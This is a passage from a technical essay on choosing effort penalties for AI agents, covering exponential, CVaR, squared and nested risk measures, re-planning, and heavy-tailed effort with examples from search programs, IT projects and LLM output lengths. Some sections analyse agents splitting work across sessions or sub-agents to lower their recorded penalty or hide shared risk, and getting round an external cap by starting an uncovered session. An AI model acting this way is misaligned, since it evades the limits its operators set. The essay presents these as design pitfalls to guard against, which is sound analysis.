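| Exponential, θ = 0.5 | 10 | 10.7 | 54.0 | Steady |

The agent picks the risky plan only if θ is below about 0.004, and the steady plan once θ is above about 0.3.

The mean-and-variance approximation works well for the mixed plan at θ = 0.1, giving 8.8. For the risky plan it gives 14.9, less than half the true value of 30.8, because the exponential penalty also depends on the distribution's skew and every finer feature of its shape, and a rare run of 60 units makes these large.

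Anyone who takes a value of θ from the literature has to check its sign and scale. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (Smith and Chapman, 2021) writes the exponent as −θ/2 times the cost, so θ = 0.1 here is θ = −0.2 in that paper's notation. A designer who entered +0.2 in software that follows the paper's convention would get a risk-seeking agent, which would give the risky plan a penalty of 5.5 and choose it.

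### Why past effort drops out

Suppose an agent has already used n units of effort. The exponential charge for the whole run is then

$$e^{\theta(n + \text{remaining effort})} = e^{\theta n} \times e^{\theta \cdot \text{remaining effort}}$$

The factor exp(θn) is the same for every way of continuing, so it can't change which one is best. The agent can therefore plan backwards from the goal, as with the mean, without keeping a running total. The one difference is that costs multiply along the way instead of adding. At each state x, the agent computes

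$$V(x) = \min_a\; e^{\theta c(x,a)} \sum_y P(y \mid x,a)\,V(y)$$

where c is the effort of action a, P is the probability that the action leads to state y, and V is 1 once the task is over.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that the mean and the exponential are the only continuous criteria, apart from equivalent ways of writing them, that an agent can always optimise by backward planning on the original states. The proof covers tasks with a fixed number of steps. Learning the whole distribution of outcomes in each state, as some modern methods do, doesn't add any other criteria.

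The squared charge fails their test because a fixed amount of past effort can reverse its ranking. An agent that starts fresh prefers the mixed plan to the risky one, but an agent that has already used 250 units prefers the risky plan, because the quarter of a unit it saves on average now matters more than its spread. An agent planning with a squared charge must therefore keep a running total of its effort. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, show that adding such a total to the state turns these problems into ordinary ones. The method is general but takes more computation. Smith and Chapman also found that computation increased in their experiments with CVaR, which needs an extra state variable too.

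For past effort to drop out when the agent can abandon a task, the value of success has to be inside the exponential too. The agent then minimises

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\,\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta(C - V)}\right]$$

where V is now the value it obtains, 20 for a success at the retry task and 0 for giving up. After any number of failures, giving up contributes a factor of 1. One more attempt, followed by giving up if it fails, contributes

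$$e^{\theta}\left(0.1\,e^{-20\theta} + 0.9\right)$$

At θ = 0.08 the factor is 0.997, slightly better than giving up, so the agent makes the attempt. If it fails, it faces the same comparison again, so it continues until it succeeds. At θ = 0.1 the factor is 1.010, and the agent never starts. The behaviour changes at a θ of about 0.085, and no value of θ makes the agent try for a while and then stop.

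The agent's behaviour is all-or-nothing, as with a mean penalty, but it values the task much less. At θ = 0.08, the retry task is worth as much to it as a certain 1.7 units of value, compared with 10 for an agent penalised on the mean. The exponential's simplicity is a disadvantage if a designer wants an agent that quits after a long run of failures, because such an agent has to take past effort into account.

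The designer could instead follow the general template and subtract the exponential penalty from the expected value. With θ at 0.1, the agent then commits to a limit of 17 attempts. But if all 17 fail, it would have the same reasons to allow itself 17 more, as it would under the worst-case penalty.

Designers often train agents with discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards and costs. This also removes the advantage, because the best action under an exponential penalty then depends on how much time has passed. Marthe and colleagues describe a fix in which θ changes at every step. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) reports that research on the discounted case is still limited, and that its authors knew of no earlier learning algorithm for small, fully listed sets of states that finds the best policy that stays the same over time. Without discounting, the exponential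 penalty works with a modified form of Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns the value of each action by trial.

### Risk-sensitive control

Engineers have used exponential penalties since the 1970s, under the name risk-sensitive control. Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) introduced them for decision processes with finitely many states and gave methods for finding the best policy. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), credit that paper with starting the field and note that "risk-sensitive" has become almost a synonym for the exponential criterion, mainly because that criterion remains mathematically manageable.

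A year later, Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, applied the exponential penalty to machines whose position or speed changes in proportion to the controls, with random noise. The ordinary version of this problem penalises squared errors and squared control effort, and the best controller can ignore the noise. Jacobson showed that when the exponential is applied to those squared terms, the best controller is still linear but depends on the size of the noise. He also showed that the controllers are the same as those for certain games without randomness. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, then proved that a modified form of the rule about ignoring noise still holds under the exponential penalty.

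*Risk Sensitive Utility*, which follows a later book by Whittle, illustrates the modified rule with an object that is some distance from its target. In one version of the example, the distance is 6 units, the controller moves the object by u, and noise w with a variance of 1 then moves it again. The cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[u^2 + (6 - u + w)^2\right]$$

A controller that minimises the mean penalty moves the object 3 units, regardless of the noise. With an exponential penalty, the best move is 6/(2 − θ) units, which is 4 at θ = 0.5 and 5 at θ = 0.8. The controller moves the object further because noise increases the exponential penalty more when the object is still far from the target.

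The controller acts as if an opponent, Whittle's "phantom other", were choosing the noise to make things worse, while incurring a penalty that rises with the size of the push. At θ = 0.5, the controller leaves the object 2 units from the target and the opponent pushes it 2 units further away. A larger θ reduces the opponent's penalty for pushing. If θ is too large, the controller's own penalty becomes infinite. The course notes call this "neurotic breakdown", the point at which pessimism completely overrides what the controller knows about the noise.

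The same reading applies to the three plans. The exponential penalty is the highest value that an opponent could reach by changing the probabilities, if it has to pay for the change:

$$\rho(C) = \max_Q \left\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[C] - \frac{1}{\theta}\,D(Q \,\|\, P) \right\}$$

Here P is the forecast, Q is the opponent's replacement for it, and D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With θ at 0.1, the opponent raises the chance of the risky plan's bad run from 5% to about 93%. This raises the mean to 56 units, and subtracting 25.2 for the change from P to Q gives the penalty of 30.8. With CVaR at t = 10%, the imagined opponent could raise that chance to 50% at most, but nothing was subtracted for the change.

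This connects the exponential penalty to H-infinity control, a branch of engineering that designs for the worst case. An H-infinity controller limits how much the system can amplify any disturbance of a given total energy into errors, without assuming which disturbances are likely. Smith and Chapman report that, for linear systems that run indefinitely with squared penalties, one such controller is identical to the exponential one. Economists later adopted the idea. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* traces it from Jacobson and Whittle to 1999 work by Hansen and colleagues, which reinterpreted risk sensitivity as a preference for decisions that still work when the model is wrong.

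On this reading, a designer who distrusts the forecast has a reason to use the exponential effort penalty even if the user has no particular dislike of risk. Like CVaR, though, the penalty gives no protection against overruns of a kind that the forecast leaves out.

### Choosing the curvature

θ is hard to choose. Smith and Chapman consider the exponential penalty easy to interpret when θ is small, because it is nearly a weighted sum of mean and variance. When θ is larger, the penalty combines infinitely many features of the distribution, and they argue that this makes it harder to set and harder to know when it is appropriate. By contrast, a designer can explain CVaR's parameter to a customer as a share of runs.

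θ expresses how quickly extra effort becomes more harmful. At θ = 0.1, the penalty for one more unit doubles about every 7 units, so a unit at the end of a 60-unit run adds about 245 times as much penalty as one at the end of a 5-unit run. Under a squared penalty, it adds 12 times as much. Few designers who chose θ = 0.1 because it gives a sensible penalty for the mixed plan would have intended a factor of 245.

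Economists compare such curves with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz define as the curvature of a utility function relative to its slope. For a charge on effort C, the coefficient is θ at every C if the charge is exponential, and 1/C if it is squared. At 10 units, the squared charge produces as much caution as an exponential charge with θ = 0.1, but at 60 units it produces only as much as one with θ = 0.017. The exponential suits a designer who wants the same caution about a gamble of a few minutes in long and short jobs, while the square suits one who cares less about a few minutes when a job has already taken hours.

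The exact curve may matter less than this suggests. Sladky's *Risk sensitive and mean variance optimality in Markov decision processes* cites Kirkwood's result that a well-chosen exponential approximates other utility functions very well in most cases. The retry task is an exception, because a squared charge makes the agent stop after 20 attempts and no exponential that includes both value and effort can reproduce that.

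The choice of penalty is least arbitrary when the designer can measure the harm. If each extra unit of effort only adds to an electricity bill, the harm is proportional to effort, and any curved penalty would make the agent too cautious. If the harm starts at a fixed deadline, a threshold penalty describes it better than a squared one.

### Splitting a task into parts

A squared penalty also depends on how work is divided into jobs. A 20-unit job incurs a penalty of 0.05 × 400 = 20, but the same work incurs only 5 if the agent records it as four jobs of 5 units. An agent that can start new sessions or hand work to other agents therefore has a reason to divide its work, even if this saves no effort. In the retry task, an agent that recorded each attempt as a separate job would incur a penalty of 0.05 for every attempt and would never give up.

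The opposite mistake is to count too much as one task. If the running total covers a whole day, an agent that used 20 units of effort on other work in the morning won't start the retry task in the afternoon, because its first attempt would add 2.05 to the penalty. The designer can avoid both problems by defining a task as one user request and adding up the effort of every session and agent that works on it. This requires a measure of effort that still counts work passed to another session or agent.

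The exponential penalty is harder to reduce by splitting the task. If the parts are independent, the penalty for the whole equals the sum of the penalties for the parts. With θ at 0.1, three independent runs of the risky plan have a penalty of 92.4 whether the designer penalises them together or separately. But if one failure makes all three runs go badly, the penalty for the total is 150, while the separate penalties still add up to 92.4. An agent could hide this shared risk by splitting the task, so the designer would still have to penalise the total.

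## What happens when the agent re-plans partway

A language-model agent rarely fixes its whole plan in advance. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses its next step. At each choice, it can reapply its effort penalty to whatever is still uncertain. Under some penalties, the agent then drops its original plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

A penalty is time-consistent if this never occurs. *Controlled Markov Chains with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015) says that a plan that is best for the whole task must still be best for the part that remains. It also defines time consistency in terms of penalties. If plan A's penalty at the next step will be at least as high as plan B's, whatever happens in between, then A's penalty must be at least as high as B's now. An agent with a time-consistent penalty may still change course when it finds that its forecast was wrong.

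### A plan that the agent abandons

Suppose a task takes 5 units of effort, but one run in ten then hits a snag. The agent can clear the snag with a safe method that always takes 30 more units, or with a gamble that takes 20 more with probability 0.9 and 100 more with probability 0.1. The agent's penalty is CVaR with t at 10%.

At the start, the worst tenth of runs are exactly the runs with a snag. Their mean effort is 35 units with the safe method and 5 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 33 with the gamble, so the agent plans to gamble. Once the agent has hit the snag, the gamble's worst tenth is the outcome that takes 100 more units. The gamble's CVaR is now 105, so the agent switches to the safe method.

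| Penalty | Start: safe | Start: gamble | Snag: safe | Snag: gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 7.8 | 35 | 33 |
| CVaR, t = 10% | 35 | 33 | 35 | 105 |
| Exponential, θ = 0.1 | 15.7 | 59.0 | 35 | 82.0 |
| Worst case | 35 | 105 | 35 | 105 |

Only the CVaR agent reverses its choice. Its original plan had a CVaR of 33, but the plan it ends up following has a CVaR of 35. It would have rejected an alternative with a CVaR of 34 in favour of a plan it was never going to carry out. A bound on the original plan's CVaR does not limit the agent's effort if the agent will abandon that plan halfway. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) describes the same problem in finance, where an investor who hedges under CVaR and re-plans later can underestimate the capital needed to cover losses.

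Marthe and colleagues identify independence as the property that CVaR lacks. Independence requires that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same third prospect. At the snag, the safe method has the lower CVaR. At the start, both methods are mixed with a 90% chance of no snag, and the ranking reverses.

### The retry task starts again

In the retry task, the agent with a worst-case penalty commits to seven attempts. After seven failures, its prospects are the same as at the start, so it allows itself seven more, and so on. If it re-plans after every failure, it always has seven attempts left.

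With CVaR at 10%, the first limit is also 7 and the agent restarts in the same way. It expected a score of 3.4, but it never gives up, which scores −11.85 by its original standard.

The agent with a variance penalty and κ at 0.1 initially allows itself 12 attempts. If it re-plans after 12 failures, it allows itself 12 more, because the effort already spent is fixed and adds nothing to the variance of the remaining effort. *Mean-Variance Policy for Discrete-time Cone Constrained Markets* (2014) notes that investors who weigh mean against variance also have an incentive to abandon their original policy partway through.

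The worst-case agent restarts because it combines the worst case, which is time-consistent on its own, with expected value. Kováčová and Rudloff (2018), in *Time consistency of the mean-risk problem*, point out that an agent that trades the mean against risk at a fixed weight is in general time-inconsistent, even if the risk measure on its own is consistent. At the start, the run has a 48% chance of reaching an eighth attempt, so that attempt adds 0.48 × 2 = 0.96 units of expected value. It adds a full unit to the maximum, however unlikely the run is to reach it. After seven failures the chance is 100%, and the same attempt adds 2 units of value for 1 unit of penalty.

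Changing the weight during the run fixes this. In the retry task, the designer can divide λ by the probability, forecast at the start, that the run would get this far. λ is then 1.88 after six failures, so the agent makes a seventh attempt, and 2.09 after seven, so it stops. Finding the right weights is harder in general. Kováčová and Rudloff avoid choosing them by working backwards through the task and computing every efficient combination of mean and risk at each stage. The investor picks one combination at the start, and the strategy that achieves it implies the later weights.

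The squared penalty doesn't need this fix. Effort already spent increases the penalty for the next attempt, so the agent still stops after 20 attempts. A threshold penalty also keeps its limit if the threshold applies to the whole run. Both have the independence property because the agent calculates the penalty for each run separately and then averages the results.

### Committing to the first plan

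The most direct remedy is to make the agent follow its original plan. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) describes such a strategy as optimal only when viewed from the first stage, with no revision allowed later. A designer can get much the same result by scoring whole runs from the start during training. If the agent then simply acts as trained, it does not reapply the penalty partway through a run.

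Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, show that a committed agent's behaviour can look strange partway through. Their simulated agent starts in the top left corner of a grid. It earns 3 if it leaves on the right, loses 2 if it quits on the left, and loses 15 if it falls off the bottom. Any move may accidentally push it down a row, and moves right do so twice as often as moves left. With CVaR at 18%, the committed agent heads right from every square, even on the bottom row. An agent that started on the bottom row with the same 18% would go left and quit. The runs that reach the bottom row are already in the tail of the original distribution, so the committed agent considers only their average result. An agent that applies the 18% rule afresh at each step also sets off to the right, but turns back if an accident drops it to a lower row.

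Commitment does more harm when the forecast is wrong. Suppose the agent at the snag learns that the gamble takes 100 units with probability 0.2, not 0.1. The gamble's mean is now 36 units, against 30 for the safe method. An agent that must follow its plan still gambles, although the gamble is now worse even by the standard of the original plan.

### Carrying the remaining tail budget

A more flexible agent commits to its original objective but not to particular actions. The booking formula for CVaR makes this possible. If the agent fixes its booking at the start and tracks how much is left, each run has its own charge, and the agent can re-plan any number of times. It can use the running total to work out how its present choice affects the distribution as seen from the start. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits this method to Bäuerle and Ott.

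In the snag example, the agent books 5 units and has used them all when it reaches the snag. Each further unit adds 10 to the penalty, so the agent compares 280 for the gamble with 300 for the safe method and gambles, as planned. If it learns that the chance of the bad outcome is 0.2, it compares 360 with 300 and switches to the safe method, a change justified by the new information. In the retry task, it books 7 units. The penalty already includes the first seven attempts, but an eighth would add 10 to it for a gain of 2, so the agent stops after seven.

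Another version adjusts the tail fraction, t, instead of the booking. At the snag, t rises from 10% to 100%, because every run that reaches it is in the original tail.

Such a policy may need exponential memory, as in Meggendorfer's example. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reports that training with this method also gives sparse rewards, and that designers often resort to ad hoc caps on reward or specially ordered training tasks. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) investigates known failures of the version that adjusts t, and concludes that the usual practice of training one policy to cover every level of risk is "structurally flawed". A language-model agent would also have to pass on the remaining budget whenever it summarises its memory or starts a new session, or it would begin again with a full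 budget.

### Nested risk measures

A nested risk measure makes the agent consistent by building later re-planning into the penalty. It has the form

$$\rho(C) = c_0 + \rho_0\bigl(c_1 + \rho_1(c_2 + \rho_2(c_3 + \cdots))\bigr)$$

where c with a subscript is the effort of one step and each ρ is an ordinary risk measure, applied with what the agent knows at that point. The agent calculates from the inside out. At the snag, CVaR at 10% is 30 further units for the safe method and 100 for the gamble, so the agent will choose the safe method. Seen from the start, the task then takes 5 or 35 units, with a CVaR of 35. The agent never plans to gamble, so it has nothing to abandon.

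Andrzej Ruszczyński developed this approach for Markov decision processes in 2010, and Ahmadi and colleagues apply it to tasks with a goal in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning*. Their example is a rover that crosses a grid with obstacles in a quarter of the cells. Each move carries a penalty of 1 for fuel, a collision carries a penalty of 5, and the rover doesn't always go where it steers. The best policy depends only on the rover's present cell, so the rover doesn't need to keep a running total of its penalties.

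Ahmadi and colleagues then moved a few obstacles at random and simulated 100 runs of each policy. On the largest grid, 58% of runs ended in a collision under the policy with the lowest mean cost, compared with 21% under nested CVaR over the worst 70% of outcomes at each step and 15% over the worst 30%. They report each policy's penalty but not its fuel use, so the results don't show how much extra effort the safer routes took.

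The drawback of nested CVaR is that its caution compounds across stages. At t = 10%, the imagined opponent behind CVaR can multiply a probability by 10 at each stage, or by 1,000 over three stages. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, the nested agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid about a one in ten thousand chance of losing 5. In the grid with the drop at the bottom, it quits on the first square. Even when stages are independent, nested CVaR adds up their separate CVaRs and so overstates the CVaR of the total.

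Dividing a task into more stages can therefore make the agent more cautious. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, consider a chain of stages that each yield a gain of 1 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 1 otherwise. Under ordinary CVaR, a longer chain is better because gains accumulate and repeated losses become rare. Under nested CVaR at 10%, each extra stage counts as a further loss of 1.

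Nesting also inflates a constant risk per step. When t is 10%, a 5% chance of disaster counts as 50%, and the 90% chance that each attempt fails in the retry task counts as 100%. If the agent counts the value of success inside the nested measure, it starts the retry task only if t is above about 95%, and then it never gives up. For an agent that keeps trying, the nested penalty is infinite at any t up to 90%. This is a counterexample to the claim in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning* that the penalty is always finite when every policy has some chance of reaching the goal.

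### A cap from outside

A cap set at seven attempts stops the agent after the seventh, even if it would now prefer to continue. But a cap only limits effort and doesn't make the agent follow its plan. In the snag example, a cap of 35 units would make the planned gamble less attractive, because a run that needed 100 more units would end unfinished.

The worst-case agent also has a reason to get round the cap. After seven failures, it values permission for seven more attempts at 3.4 units, so it would spend up to that much effort to get it, perhaps by starting a new session that the cap doesn't cover. An agent with a squared charge has no such incentive once it has reached its own limit.

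### Is changing one's mind a fault?

Most of the technical literature treats time-inconsistency as a defect. Gagne and Dayan say the most basic requirement of long-run planning is that a decision-maker's future self will willingly carry out its present intentions. *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* (2015) describes a second line of research that accepts inconsistency as inherent in the problem. Kováčová and Rudloff mention one idea from this research, which is to treat the problem as a game where the agent predicts what its later self will do and plans around it. In the snag example, the agent would predict that it will choose the safe method, so it would value the plan at 35 from the start and take the alternative with a CVaR of 34 if there is one.

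The argument against changing course at the snag is that the agent already knew one run in ten would hit a snag and had decided what to do if it did. The argument for changing course is that the nine runs in ten without a snag are no longer possible, and it is unclear why they should affect the choice between 30 units for certain and a 10% chance of 100.

*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) gives a new proof of a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer. The theorem covers time-consistent risk measures that never fall when effort rises, go up by exactly the amount of any fixed addition to effort, and penalise every overrun that has some chance of happening. If such a measure depends, at the start, only on the distribution of total effort, it must be an exponential penalty or one of its limits, the mean and the worst case.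 The theorem does not apply to the squared charge, because a fixed addition raises that charge by a different amount. Beiglböck and colleagues consider the condition on the distribution too strong, since two prospects can have the same distribution while one becomes known early and the other late. If the measure may also depend on when information arrives, nested measures are available as well.

It is doubtful that an effort penalty should depend on when the agent learns how much effort a plan will take. Suppose one run in ten of the risky plan shows a warning sign, and half of those runs go on to take 60 units. The distribution is the same as before, 5 units in 95% of runs and 60 in 5%. But nested CVaR at 10% rises from 32.5 to 60, because the agent treats both the warning and the bad outcome after it as certain. An agent with this penalty has a reason to skip a diagnostic test that takes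 no effort, unless it could act on the result.

At the snag, the right choice depends on whom the penalty protects. An operator with thousands of runs cares about the worst tenth of all of them and does better if the agent gambles. A user waiting for the one run that hit the snag may well prefer 30 more units for certain. In the retry task, nothing similar justifies the agent's second limit of seven, because a failed attempt gives no information about the next one. Anyone who chose a cautious penalty to avoid very long runs gets them anyway.

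## Heavy-tailed effort

Very long runs of the retry task are rare, because the chance of needing more than n attempts is 0.9^n. Other tasks have much longer runs. A distribution has a heavy tail if its chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and so eventually more slowly than in any version of the retry task, however small the chance of success per attempt. With a heavy tail, some penalties are infinite and others are hard to estimate from past runs.

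### The Pareto distribution

The standard example is the Pareto distribution, or power law. Effort is never below a minimum m, and the chance that it exceeds x is

$$P(C > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for } x \ge m$$

A lower exponent α means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides the chance of exceeding x by 2 to the power α, however large x is. With α at 1.5 and a minimum of 1 unit, 19% of runs exceed 3 units, 3.2% exceed 10, 0.1% exceed 100 and 0.003% exceed 1,000.

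Sorting the runs into bands of 1 to 2 units of effort, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on shows which penalties are finite. Each band has 2 to the power α times fewer runs than the one before, but its runs take twice as much effort. If α is above 1, each band adds less to the mean than the previous one, and the mean is finite. If α is 1 or less, each band adds at least as much as the previous one, and the mean is infinite. The square of effort quadruples from band to band, so its mean is finite only if α is above 2. An exponential charge grows so fast that its mean is infinite for every α.

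| Penalty | Finite if | Value for α = 1.5, minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | α > 1 | 3 |
| Quantile, t = 10% | Always | 4.6 |
| CVaR, t = 10% | α > 1 | 13.9 |
| MAD, κ = 0.4 | α > 1 | 3.9 |
| Threshold at 15, κ = 2 | α > 1 | 4.0 |
| Variance or semi-variance | α > 2 | Infinite |
| Squared effort | α > 2 | Infinite |
| Exponential, any θ | Never | Infinite |
| Worst case | Never | Infinite |

The main values come from three short formulas:

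$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \frac{\alpha m}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \mathrm{VaR}_t = m\,t^{-1/\alpha}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_t = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\,\mathrm{VaR}_t$$

With α at 1.5, CVaR is three times the quantile whatever t is. With α at 1.1, it is eleven times the quantile.

With a variance penalty, an agent would prefer a plan that always takes 1,000 units to the Pareto plan in the table, which takes 3 on average but has infinite variance and therefore an infinite penalty.

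Some authors use "heavy-tailed" only for power laws with α below 2. Here it also covers the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of effort is normally distributed. A lognormal has a finite mean and variance, so most of the penalties in the table are finite, but the exponential penalty is still infinite.

### Why averages of past runs are usually too low

A designer who doesn't know the distribution has to estimate the mean from past runs. For the plan with α = 1.5, the true mean is 3, and the longest 1% of runs, those above 21.5 units, account for more than a fifth of all effort. But 37% of samples of a hundred runs contain no run that long, and the mean effort in those samples averages about 2.4.

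As the sample grows, the share of averages below the true mean approaches 1/α, which is two thirds here. The other third include an exceptionally long run and are often much too high. A larger sample reduces the typical error, but halving it takes eight times as many runs, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite.

The measured variance tends to grow about tenfold for every thousandfold increase in the number of runs, because it has no finite value to converge to. A designer who sets κ using a hundred runs and then collects a hundred thousand would find a much higher penalty for the same plan. If α is below 1, the estimate of mean effort also tends to grow with more data.

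### Search programs

Some of the clearest evidence for such tails comes from programs that solve puzzles by trial and error. Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, believed they were the first to find heavy-tailed distributions in a purely computational setting. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, measured them on a range of problems.

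They studied backtracking search, in which a program fills in one value at a time and undoes its latest choices when it gets stuck. They made the program choose at random between options that looked about equally good, then ran it up to 10,000 times on the same problem. One problem was to complete a partly filled 11 × 11 grid so that every symbol appears once in each row and column. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were unfinished after 100,000. Those runs alone raise the mean to at least 500. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks and 5% were unfinished after a million.

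Gomes and colleagues estimated α for eight combinations of problem and program and got values from 0.10 to 0.67, all low enough for an infinite mean. They stopped most runs at a million backtracks. The true mean is finite, because a program left running would eventually exhaust every possibility, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and in practice a program seldom reaches the end. Many researchers had already switched from the mean to the median as a measure of how hard a problem was, because the mean kept changing as they added runs.

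They attribute this to a few critical variables that largely determine the rest of the solution. A program that sets these well at the start finishes quickly, but one that sets them badly can spend an exponentially long time trying combinations of values for the other variables when no combination can work. A coding agent that settles on a wrong diagnosis early and then tries many fixes may have the same problem.

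Not every search has a heavy tail. Gomes and colleagues found none in problems without a solution, or in some of the easy solvable ones. On one of the planning problems, the tail disappeared when they used local search, which starts with a complete guess and changes it a little at a time. The tail therefore depends on the method as well as the task, so an agent may be able to avoid it by switching methods.

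### Cost overruns in IT projects

Cost overruns in people's software projects also have a long tail. In *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2013) examined 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. For one sixth of the projects, the overrun averaged 200%. The rest must therefore have finished slightly under budget on average, so 27% is typical of neither group.

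Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues later studied 5,392 projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) and found that overruns follow a power law. Their *Author's clarification* (2023) adds that 4,677 of the projects had a cost overrun value, and that 1,870 of these values were above 1 and 495 were above 2. If the tail were exactly Pareto from 1 upwards, these two counts would imply an α of about 1.9, which gives a finite mean but an infinite variance.

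*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), a newer comparison of 23 project types, concludes that IT projects have a uniquely high cost risk. According to Percival's summary, *When IT projects go wild*, the paper's estimate of α for IT projects is 0.92, and the 18% of projects that ran more than 50% over budget had an average overrun of 453%. If α really is below 1, that average is unstable and would probably rise as researchers added more projects.

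The values of 1.9 and 0.92 come from different samples and different starting points for the tail, so they don't directly contradict each other. But only one of them implies a finite mean, and a designer with a few hundred past runs would find it even harder to tell the two cases apart. Overruns measure cost relative to a budget, so the tail reflects bad budgeting as well as variable effort.

### How long language models' answers are

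A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each partly at random, until it produces a special token that ends the answer. The same prompt can therefore lead to a short or long answer. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) measures this variation using 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

Averaged over the prompts, the 99th percentile of answer length was 10.77 times the median, and the 90th percentile was 4.62 times the median. The longest tenth of answers accounted for 35.7% of all tokens. These three figures would be 6.6, 3.3 and 33% for an exponential distribution, and 13.6, 2.9 and 46% for a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5. The tail is heavier than exponential, but the longest answers account for a much smaller share of tokens than they would under the Pareto distribution.

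The researchers then fitted several standard distributions to the 100 lengths for each prompt and counted how often a statistical test accepted the fit.

| Distribution | Prompts with an acceptable fit |
|---|---|
| Log-t | 93.1% |
| Log-t with a fixed tail setting | 90.6% |
| Lognormal | 60.3% |
| Gamma | 32.0% |
| Weibull | 19.0% |
| Exponential | 10.7% |

In a log-t distribution, the logarithm of the length follows Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal. The test is somewhat lenient because the researchers used the same lengths to fit each curve and to check it. A hundred answers also give little information about lengths that occur once in a thousand answers.

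The paper offers a theorem to explain the tail. Suppose each answer has its own fixed chance p of ending after any given token, and p varies between answers to the same prompt. An answer that begins as a long essay has a low p, for instance, and one that begins as a single sentence has a high p. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p to the power α − 1, the chance that an answer exceeds n tokens eventually falls in proportion to

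$$\frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}$$

For a fixed p, answer length has an exponential tail, but the mixture has a power-law tail because the longest answers nearly all come from the lowest values of p. The paper justifies the assumption by arguing that early choices largely determine what kind of answer the model writes, but it doesn't measure p directly.

The retry task shows how this works. Suppose the agent doesn't know the chance of success per attempt and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is then

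$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

which has the same tail as a Pareto distribution with α at 1. The agent's expected number of attempts is infinite, although it would be finite for any particular p above zero. Uncertainty about how hard a task is can therefore produce a heavy tail by itself.

The theorem and the fitted curve differ at extreme lengths. A log-t tail eventually falls more slowly than any power law, so a log-t distribution never has a finite mean, whereas a power law has one if α is above 1. Under the log-t fit, the average is finite only because output length is limited, and as an operator raises that limit, the model's predicted average length rises without bound.

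### Scheduling by mean plus CVaR

The same paper uses the fitted distributions to decide which requests a busy server should handle first. Running the shortest jobs first reduces the average wait, but if the server mistakes a long job for a short one, all the requests behind it are delayed. The scheduler therefore gives each request the score

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + \beta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{10\%}(C)$$

and runs the request with the lowest score first. C is the predicted output length, with the server's maximum length as an upper limit. The weight β rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as the queue gets longer, because a long job then delays more people. To stop long jobs from waiting forever, the scheduler also multiplies a request's score by 0.9 for every 30 seconds that it has waited.

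Apart from its scale, this is the mixture of mean and CVaR that led the agent to choose the mixed plan, with w between 0.09 and 0.33. If the three plans were jobs in the queue, the scheduler would run the mixed plan first at any β in its range.

In a test with 100 requests per second on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the scheduler's average latency was 0.67 seconds per token. Latency was 2.31 times as high with the best alternative, which ranks requests by predicted relative length, and 4.73 times as high when the server took requests in order of arrival. On OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, the scheduler's average latency was 3.00 seconds per token, compared with 4.96 for the best alternative.

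Most of the improvement came from a better estimate of the mean. Ranking requests by the mean of the fitted distribution alone, without the CVaR term, gave a latency of 0.75 seconds, about half that of the best alternative. Adding the CVaR term lowered latency by a further 11%. It had a larger effect on slow requests, reducing the latency that one request in ten exceeded from 1.21 seconds to 0.96.

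The choice of distribution mattered more than the CVaR term. Replacing the log-t fit with a lognormal one raised average latency to 1.63 seconds, even with the CVaR term included. The scheduler only changes the order of the jobs, so these results don't show whether an agent using the same score would choose plans that take less effort.

### When to stop a long run

In the original retry task, thirty failures don't change the expected remaining effort. With a Pareto tail, the expected remaining effort grows as the run continues. If α is 1.5 and a run has already taken 30 units, it will take another 60 on average. At 100 units, it will take another 200. *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs?* describes the same pattern in search programs, where a run that has taken longer than expected will probably take much longer still.

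The agent should therefore give up at some point, and for a Pareto distribution the best point has a simple formula. Suppose a finished run is worth v, each unit of effort costs c, and an unfinished run is worth nothing. With a cap at β units, the expected result is

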